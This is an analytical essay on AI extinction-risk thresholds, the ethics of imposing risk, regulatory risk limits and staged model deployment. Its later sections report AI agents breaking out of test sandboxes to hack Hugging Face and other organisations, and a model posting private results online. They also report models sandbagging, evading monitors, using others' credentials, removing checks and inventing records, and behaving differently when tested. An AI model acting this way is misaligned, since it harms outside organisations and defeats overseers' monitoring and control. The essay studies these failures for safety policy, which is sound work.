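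Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as its annual hazard, multiplied by the value of a year of life in years of consumption, is no greater than the growth it brings. At the start, the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, so society should go ahead. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and society should stop when that value reaches ten. How soon this happens depends on γ.

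| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ at 1, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With γ at 2 or 3, people get most of the benefit of wealth fairly early as they grow richer, so they have little reason to keep risking extinction for more.

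If the annual hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss at the start is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.10. Society should then never switch the AI on, for any of the three values of γ. Jones describes both hazard rates as "completely made up". Since nobody can measure the real rate precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2, a developer can't use the model to justify a particular level of risk. The model does show that even people who care a great deal about growth should refuse a risk only slightly larger than the one they would accept.

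Jones also considers a singularity in which AI makes people infinitely rich. With γ at 2, a year of average American life has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A gamble on infinite wealth would therefore be worth at most a 14 percent chance of extinction (1 − 6/7). With γ at 3, the maximum is 8 percent.

Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, because it gives people more years to enjoy what they already have. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, even people with a high γ may accept a large risk of extinction. For example, if AI doubled people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years without making them any richer, and they valued all years equally, they would gain on average at any extinction risk below 50 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, the limit would be 23 percent, still higher than the 14 percent that infinite wealth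 could justify. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, and a developer whose next model will mostly write software can't claim much of that benefit for the model.

The models also understate the differences between people. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, this person would want the AI to run for about five years, while the average American would want to shut it off immediately. Jones concludes that poor people would generally be more willing to gamble. But his model gives everyone the same growth rate, and *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that AI would probably benefit some people much more than others. If the poor receive little of the growth, their willingness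 to take risks for a share of it doesn't justify exposing them to those risks.

Even when a risk is worth taking, it can be higher than it should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. By this reasoning, a developer whose AI system has benefits that exceed its risks should still pay for any safety measure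 that reduces those risks cheaply.

### Objections to the 97 percent limit

One objection to Bostrom's calculation builds on a footnote that lets P represent the share of humanity expected to die. A commenter on the paper proposed replacing a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97 percent of people, while the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about that average should be indifferent. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it is arguably better than the first, because about 240 million people would survive and could have children, while the original gamble would probably end humanity.

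Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, and that he never claimed a 97 percent risk was acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing a randomly chosen part of the population and allowing technology to progress, and that the commenter's deal leads to much more unequal outcomes. The point about inequality is reasonable, but it is hard to see why people who object to 97 percent of humanity dying would object less if the other 3 percent probably died too. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is also weak here, since a company that launches a system with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is itself doing something extremely dangerous. The commenter is right that an increase in life expectancy can't justify the launch on its own. This applies to the lower limits too, since at 44 percent the equivalent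 deal would kill 44 of every 100 people for the benefit of the other 56.

Another objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Bostrom excludes them deliberately, taking a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. Including them greatly changes the result. If humanity could survive for another 10,000 years, a ten-year delay would give up 0.1 percent of that time. Someone who cares equally about future people should therefore accept the delay if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, when future lives count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

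Bostrom defends his approach by arguing that ethics is complicated enough to justify studying one part at a time. He doesn't present the person-affecting view as his overall position, and he thinks governments are closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but governments can favour the living without being indifferent to extinction. Most people would consider it a disaster if everyone became infertile, even if nobody died sooner as a result. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, and argues that old people's concern for the young and young people's concern for the old might roughly cancel out. But a wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out this way, and people alive today can hold it as strongly as a wish for a longer life.

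In the model, a failed launch is also no worse than death. Commenters pointed out that AI could instead leave many people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life is good, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

Bostrom compares the choice to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Without surgery the patient will die fairly soon, while surgery might kill them immediately or give them many more years. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because everyone alive today will otherwise die. But a heart patient chooses the operation, and a surgeon who operates without permission commits a serious wrong even if the operation improves the patient's chances. An AI company would be imposing the risk on 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

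Supporters of going ahead can answer that nobody consented to dying of old age either, and that preventing superintelligence would deny treatment to people who want it. This answer has some force against a permanent worldwide ban, which would impose one group's choice on everyone else, but much less against a company that decides to wait. Waiting leaves people facing dangers that already existed, and they can still choose to go ahead later, though some will die before they get the chance.

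Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He sets aside future generations and more exotic considerations, and acknowledges that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives. A company that cited the 97 percent figure to defend a launch would be ignoring these serious limits. Bostrom would share some of the blame, because he presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without saying that this depends on leaving out future people and consent.

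### Who may put others at risk?

Philosophers disagree about when one person may expose another to danger, and an example shows where the main positions differ. Suppose a company wants to release a model that would give each of its billion users a benefit worth one extra month of life. The release would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people.

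On the expected welfare view, the company should add up all the benefits and harms, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the best total. The benefits here are worth about 83 million years of life. The expected number of deaths is 800,000, and if each victim loses 40 years, the expected harm is 32 million years. The release is therefore justified unless a safer option has a better total. This view requires the company to consider everyone, including people who would never buy its product, and it explains why society accepts useful but dangerous things such as cars. Its weakness is that it gives no weight to who benefits and who dies, so a large enough gain for some people can justify almost any danger to others.

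Someone who emphasises rights would object that each of the 7 billion people who don't use the model faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for the benefit of others. People have a right not to be killed, and arguably a right not to face a substantial risk of it without their consent. But almost everything people do endangers somebody. A driver can't ask every pedestrian for permission, and requiring consent for every risk would make ordinary life impossible. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974, and nobody has found an obvious probability at which exposing someone to danger begins to violate their rights.

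One solution is to allow risks for which the victims could receive full compensation, but money can't compensate someone for their own death, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it. Another is to let a democratic government consent for its citizens, which is how countries approve power stations and airports. But no single government can consent for the whole world.

The fairness view starts from the fact that people constantly endanger one another and usually benefit from the arrangement. Drivers endanger each other, but each also gets to drive. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The release in the example fails this test because 7 billion people share the danger and get nothing in return. If the company spread the benefits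 equally, the release might pass, because everyone would gain the equivalent of about 3.8 days of life against an expected loss of 1.5 days.

The fairness view fits AI development best. It doesn't let people veto every risk, and it explains why the distribution of benefits matters. It also gives people a reason to demand a say in the decision, because a company that keeps most of the profits shouldn't be the only judge of whether everyone else gains. But fairness alone doesn't limit the size of the danger. A catastrophe that kills everyone would distribute the harm equally, and an optimist could claim that even a 10 percent chance of it works to everyone's advantage. AI development therefore also needs a limit on total risk, which other dangerous industries already have.

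### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, developed its approach to tolerable risk largely in response to nuclear power. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on any member of the public, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Jones's work on spending implies something similar, since a risk below the limit is still too high if the company could reduce it cheaply.

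The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a similar goal in 1986. Under that goal, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's chance of dying suddenly in an accident, an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

Aviation regulators set a limit for each individual failure. Any single technical failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 such possible failures and divided that rate among them.

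| Risk | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British level for broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| American nuclear goal, sudden death of a nearby resident | 1 in 2,000,000 a year |
| Aviation limit for each catastrophic technical failure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour |
| A 10 percent chance of extinction, spread over ten years | 1 in 95 a year |

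AI executives have discussed risks far above these limits. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the probability of doom at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 percent. Even a 10 percent risk, spread over ten years, is about 100 times the British limit for the public. The AI Futures Project's example of a 1 percent monthly cap would allow about 1,100 times the British limit over a year.

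The executives' estimates can't be compared directly with regulatory limits. They cover AI as a whole, with no single date, while a nuclear limit covers the risk one plant imposes on the people around it. An executive can believe that the total risk is 10 percent and that his own company adds much less. But, as in the argument about rivals, several companies can each say this while the total remains high. The estimates are also guesses, whereas aviation regulators have records of millions of flights.

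In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity this decade "unacceptable", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that he also rejected risks of 8 and 6 percent, but said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. He added that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

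These statements are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can estimate the risk, Altman can't know that OpenAI has kept it below 10 percent, or below 6. He also didn't say what level would be acceptable, and even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would be far above what a nuclear regulator would allow. His more useful commitment, reported in ABC Color (2026), is that companies shouldn't train models without a solid safety case showing that they can keep them under control. An outside reviewer can examine and reject such a case, which is impossible with a private feeling that the risk is low.

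A defender of faster development could reply that nuclear and aviation limits are too strict for AI. A power station produces electricity that other plants could supply, so there is little reason to accept much danger from it. Heart patients, however, accept a risk of death during surgery that nobody would accept from a flight, because the surgery could save their lives. Similarly, if AI could cure most diseases, a higher limit might save many more lives. This is a good reason not to copy the nuclear and aviation limits directly, but it supports a higher limit only for AI that would bring those benefits, and only to the extent that people couldn't get them more safely by waiting.

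The way these industries make decisions is easier to apply to AI than their numerical risk limits. A public authority decides how much danger a nuclear operator may impose on its neighbours, and the operator has to show that it stays within that limit. AI developers still largely set their own limits, even under Europe's Code of Practice, and most of the people they endanger have no influence over them.

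### Small harms that can be repaired

Most decisions about releasing a model risk harms far smaller than extinction and are much easier to justify. Suppose a programming assistant is worth $5 million a month to its customers, but has a 1 percent chance each month of destroying data that would cost them $50 million to restore. The expected loss is $500,000 a month, a tenth of the benefit. If the customers understand the danger and the developer can pay for the damage, the developer can reasonably release the assistant and learn from any failure.

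The three ethical views largely agree in such a case. The expected benefits exceed the expected harms, the people at risk have agreed to it, and compensation keeps a few unlucky customers from bearing the losses while everyone else gains. Expected value is also a better guide here, because a developer that makes many such decisions will have successes to offset its failures.

Outsiders haven't agreed to the risk. If an AI agent damages another company's systems, its developer should pay for the repairs, but being able to pay doesn't give it permission to keep breaking in. The developer also has to be able to identify the victims and stop the harm before it spreads. This is much easier with stolen passwords, which a company can replace within a day, than with leaked medical records, which nobody can make private again.

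Even a small chance of irreversible harm can be a serious risk. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths across 8 billion people, yet it would be broadly acceptable under the British standard if a regulator looked only at each person's chance of dying. If a hundred releases each carried that risk, the expected toll would be about 800,000.

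## What does releasing a model in stages reveal, and what does it miss?

Staged deployment is meant to limit the damage from failures by releasing a model to a small number of users first. A flaw that appears in one session in 1,000 causes about ten failures in the first 10,000 sessions, and the developer can fix it before expanding the release to millions of sessions. This works only if the harm appears during the early stage, somebody notices it, and the developer is willing to stop the rollout.

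### From GPT-2 to vetted users

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Worried about malicious uses, the company published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. The misuse it feared never became widespread.

OpenAI later decided that it had been too cautious. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, so it treated GPT-2 as practice for that moment. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. If each model is much like the next, the problems found in one are a good guide to the problems of the next, and real use will expose problems that laboratory tests miss. Society also gets time to adapt. OpenAI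 calls this approach iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Mowshowitz supports releasing models in stages for now, but doubts that progress will stay gradual. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may each have been a sudden change, and that the most important changes will come when existing safety methods stop working. He also defends the caution over GPT-2. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, but OpenAI could not have undone the release, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be harmless. In his view, iterative deployment makes sense only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. This is a fair test of any staged release, because the earlier stages merely slow the launch if no result would keep the developer from opening the next one.

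When GPT-2 was released in stages in 2019, each stage was a larger version of the model, with weights anyone could download. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their frontier models' weights on servers and vary who can use a model, which tools it has and which requests it will answer. The same model can therefore be at different stages for different people at the same time.

### Claude Mythos Preview: defenders first

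Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company gave it to outside organisations in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that these organisations could search their own code for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

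The partners soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They also found that the slowest part of the work was now checking flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed, rather than discovering them. Anthropic could have tested in its own laboratory how well the model finds flaws, but it could hardly have learned there how quickly thousands of software maintainers would deal with them.

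On June 2, after several weeks of work with its partners, software maintainers and the American government, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. In the announcement, Anthropic did not mention any rate of misuse or failure that the first stage had to stay below. It expanded access mainly because it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and it warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

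Anthropic set a more demanding condition for general release. It wanted safeguards strong enough to block attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and it said it knew of no developer that had built them. It eventually divided its most capable models into two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as the page stood in late November, describes a Mythos version for vetted security teams and life scientists, and a Fable version of the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent.

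Most customers will never pass the last gate for this family of models, and don't need to. But the stages before it involved organisations with strong reasons to behave well, so their experience is good evidence of the model's usefulness to defenders and weak evidence of what criminals would do with it.

### GPT-6 Astra: most functions for everyone, a few for testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company staged access to Astra, starting with its own staff. The model had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. A period of restricted use followed, and then wider use as a coding agent. Automated monitors checked all work in which the model used tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet these requirements, including some of Astra's training.

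Before releasing Astra outside the company, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model's hacking ability was and whether its safeguards would hold. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

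The results on safeguards were encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have had to rely on separate filters to stop the other 8.5 percent. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the opportunity to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, took the opportunity in 56 percent of tests, and Astra took it in none.

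OpenAI then opened access in this order:

| Who | What they could use |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Advanced hacking functions |
| Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, from September 3 | The main model, including common cyber-defence work |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, "in the coming days" | The main model, with functions such as writing attack code blocked |
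| Defenders admitted to Daybreak Blue, later | Advanced functions for defensive work |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the timing, and Fortune (2026) describes the defensive work open to approved customers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports the block on attack code. OpenAI opened the main release because it judged that the safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It gave the order of the later steps for advanced functions but did not specify a test result that would move Astra from the small group to Daybreak Blue.

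The main model's first external stage can't have revealed much, because OpenAI planned only days between releasing it to the first organisations and to millions of paying customers. A few days is enough to catch an obvious fault, but nearly all the evidence for general release had to come from earlier tests and internal use. The separate limits on access to advanced hacking functions were more meaningful, but they also had a drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted they would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their systems.

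Exposure can also grow without a new model or new customers. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that behaves well in a ten-minute conversation may not do so after working alone for a week, so this kind of change needs its own safety check before release.

### Each stage depends on different protections

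OpenAI said in November 2026 that the protections it relies on change as a model advances. During research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the announcement, adds that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

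Much of the isolation has to go when employees start using the model for practical work.

| Stage | What the model may reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages, company code and infrastructure | The model's own good behaviour, system-level controls, live monitoring |
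| External deployment | Customers' files, tools and accounts | The same, plus refusals and filters against misuse |

This makes it risky to treat a good record at one stage as evidence of safety at the next. If a model never leaves its sandbox during training, either it never tried or the sandbox stopped it. The difference hardly matters while the sandbox is in place, but it matters a great deal once an employee connects the model to the internet. The evidence at each gate should therefore concern the protections that the next stage depends on. OpenAI's tests of Astra's behaviour before internal use fit this rule.

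Internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Staged deployment worked roughly as intended here, since customers never had the model.

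But Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared accidents during internal use to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers. Having fewer users limits how many people are affected only if the model stays within the systems where its developer put it.

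### What a quiet stage proves

OpenAI amended Astra's system card six days after launch to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Simple statistics show how unreliable a system can be even when no failures have been observed.

Suppose each session with a model has the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The probability that n sessions all pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean record that long would be very surprising. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

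(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. A popular model might handle 100 million sessions a day, and a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures every day.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
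| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the evidence can't rule out any rate up to the bound. 3,000 failures a day hardly matters if each one is a badly formatted table. But if the failure is an agent deleting a customer's records, the developer needs either much more evidence or a second safeguard that catches the failures.

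A small group would take too long to gather that evidence. A thousand testers who each ran 20 sessions a day would need 41 years to complete 300 million sessions, while the public would complete them in three days. The best argument for iterative deployment is that no practical trial will reveal the rarest failures, but this is also the reason to worry about it, because the public then discovers those failures.

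The bound also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If monitors catch only half of them, a clean record of n sessions supports a bound of 6/n, and if they catch a tenth, 30/n. This is a concern for Astra, which OpenAI found less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI hasn't shown that Astra evades monitors unprompted, but its clean record is weaker evidence of safety than the same record from a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

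Developers can get part of the evidence before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI tested on its GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted the bad replies. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for testing with deliberately difficult prompts.

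Even a very large sample can miss rare failures. With about 700,000 replies from real use, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.00286 percent of replies. That threshold is nearly seven times the simple 3/n bound because they assumed that a problem had to appear ten times before their audit would certainly notice it, and they allowed for up to ten different new problems. At 100 million replies a day, a problem just below the threshold would still appear about 2,860 times.

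Some of their forecasts were also badly wrong. They expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which better engineering may reduce.

### What the calculation leaves out

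The 3/n bound applies only if later sessions resemble earlier ones. The defenders who tried Mythos Preview didn't use it as extortionists would, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its researchers' work may not represent how other people use its models. A small group also provides less independent evidence than its session count suggests. If 1,000 people run 100 sessions each, and failures depend entirely on the user, the developer has 1,000 independent observations rather than 100,000. It could then say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 0.3 percent of similar people would encounter a failure, and it could say very little about people who want to cause harm.

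A developer can also miss a rare catastrophe even after observing many conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times daily. If one occurrence could kill thousands of people, waiting for it to appear is not an acceptable way to measure it. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for dangerous behaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. The search can find a failure that ordinary use would almost never trigger, but it doesn't reveal how often the failure will happen.

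Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of this awareness rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the awareness and less when they increased it, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. OpenAI has since found the opposite in one study, where models that reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A developer therefore can't simply add a safety margin to its test results, because it may not know whether they overstate or understate a model's safety.

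Real use partly solves this problem because it gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had a model guess whether conversations were tests or real, it identified nearly all the standard tests but mistook only about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. It mistook their simulated conversations for tests about as rarely. But an early stage of release has clues too, such as unusually heavy monitoring or users who all work for one company. A model inclined to misbehave could recognize these clues and wait for wider access. No number of early sessions without misbehavior would rule this out, because such a model would deliberately behave well in them.

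Harm that develops slowly is hard to detect in a stage that lasts only weeks. A person may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over months of conversations, none of which looks alarming. Williams and colleagues forecast that 10.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies would encourage emotional reliance, and later measured 32.1. The error may be unrelated to slow harm, but their method replaces only one reply in a conversation, so it couldn't track dependence as it developed. Job losses and damage to public knowledge are even harder to detect early, since a trial with 50 organisations may cause too little of either to notice. A developer therefore has to keep watching for these harms after general release and be prepared to change the product.

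### Longer testing or earlier release

Developers could test for longer, since a stage without incidents proves so little, but in 2025 they seemed to be testing for less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests on nearly finished models.

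Automation can partly make up for shorter testing periods. A company can generate 700,000 simulated replies far faster than people could write them, so a few days of testing now may cover more than six months did in 2023. But people still need time to invent new attacks, investigate strange results and fix what they find. Tests on a nearly finished model can also miss problems introduced in its last weeks of training.

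The situation in 2026 is better in some respects. OpenAI spent almost four more weeks on Astra after first suspecting that the model's hacking ability was Critical, and the company's blocking tests make internal access depend on results as well as a schedule. California now requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk before they release a frontier model, but the law sets no minimum testing period. OpenAI mentions outside testers in its account of its work on Astra but doesn't say how long they had, so the 2025 complaint may still apply.

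A different objection is that delaying public release may be dangerous. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, starts from the risk that AI takes power from humanity or helps a small group take it. Its author thinks the crucial moment comes when a company lets a model automate its AI research. If that model has the wrong goals, it can pass them to its successors, and a safety test before public release comes too late. The essay also argues that delaying release without slowing internal work widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else has seen. Governments and voters then have less reason to act, outside researchers have worse models to study, and power becomes more concentrated.

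The author therefore opposes delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models that could nearly or fully automate AI research, the author even suggests releasing them publicly before using them for internal research, which reverses the normal order. This would stop a company from keeping its best research tool to itself, but the company would release the model with less experience of how it behaves. The author admits that internal use may help a company assess a model, and would prefer such use to begin with less important work than AI research.

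The essay's author thinks delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but is unsure about the next one to five years. The author also sees a serious drawback to early release in giving rivals a model that speeds up their own research. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about ChatGPT, whose release brought a rush of money and attention into the field. This gave society more time to get used to chatbots, but may have made the more dangerous models arrive sooner.

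Delaying releases doesn't always make the jumps between them larger. If a company releases a model every three months, always six months after its staff begin using it, the public sees the same steps six months later. Jumps grow when the company skips releases and then publishes a much better model, or when a less careful rival publishes one first. Even a constant delay keeps the public six months behind the company's staff, which matters more as internal progress speeds up.

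The essay's author tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training because it posed little risk of global catastrophe. The author may be right about catastrophe, but underrates the damage attackers could have done while thousands of serious flaws were waiting for fixes. Defenders could use each month of restricted access to fix more of them. The case for delay is different in biology, because people can't be patched like software. It makes sense to withhold a dangerous biological function until the safeguards work and release the rest of the model, since refusing such requests harms defenders less in biology than in computer security.

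The main concern in the essay still applies when a model is restricted to selected partners. Fifty organisations searching their own software learn little about the model's wider effects, and the company's researchers can keep using it to build the next one. A developer that delays release because the model might sabotage its successors should restrict internal research first.

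## What did developers do when risk appeared before release?

In 2026, several models broke into outside systems during tests, without any customer asking them to. These break-ins did not fit the assumption behind staged deployment, that a model becomes more dangerous as more people use it. Developers responded mostly by pausing internal work, and in one case by shelving a finished model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

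In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could attack software. The agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. It announced this the next day, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and called the incident "unprecedented".

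On August 26, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. An agent can do this without any hostility towards its victim if it has a strong tendency to pursue a high score and enough skill to break into systems that might help.

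No customers had access at this stage, but OpenAI had more than a thousand agents working at once, so the number of people with access was a poor guide to the possible damage. Many organisations besides Hugging Face were also affected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

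Other developers had similar problems. On July 30, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each break-in came from a single run, that is one in every 47,000 runs, so a developer that checked only a few thousand would probably have found none. In August, Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked a company during a security test run by an outside firm. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

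OpenAI's released products had better protection than its research systems. OpenAI reported in September that its later tests suggested the product safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Developers have a reason to test models without such safeguards, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. But the most dangerous version of a model may therefore exist before release, and its developer has to contain it by other means. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't monitored all the other work in which models used tools.

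### OpenAI's summer pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped the kind of activity that had gone wrong, which was running frontier models on its research computers when they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some had to wait for further changes.

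OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of the training for Astra. During the pause, it strengthened the isolation of its research computers, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. It then continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls. OpenAI described this work in its August 18 announcement but didn't name any test result that the new protections had to achieve before the pause could end.

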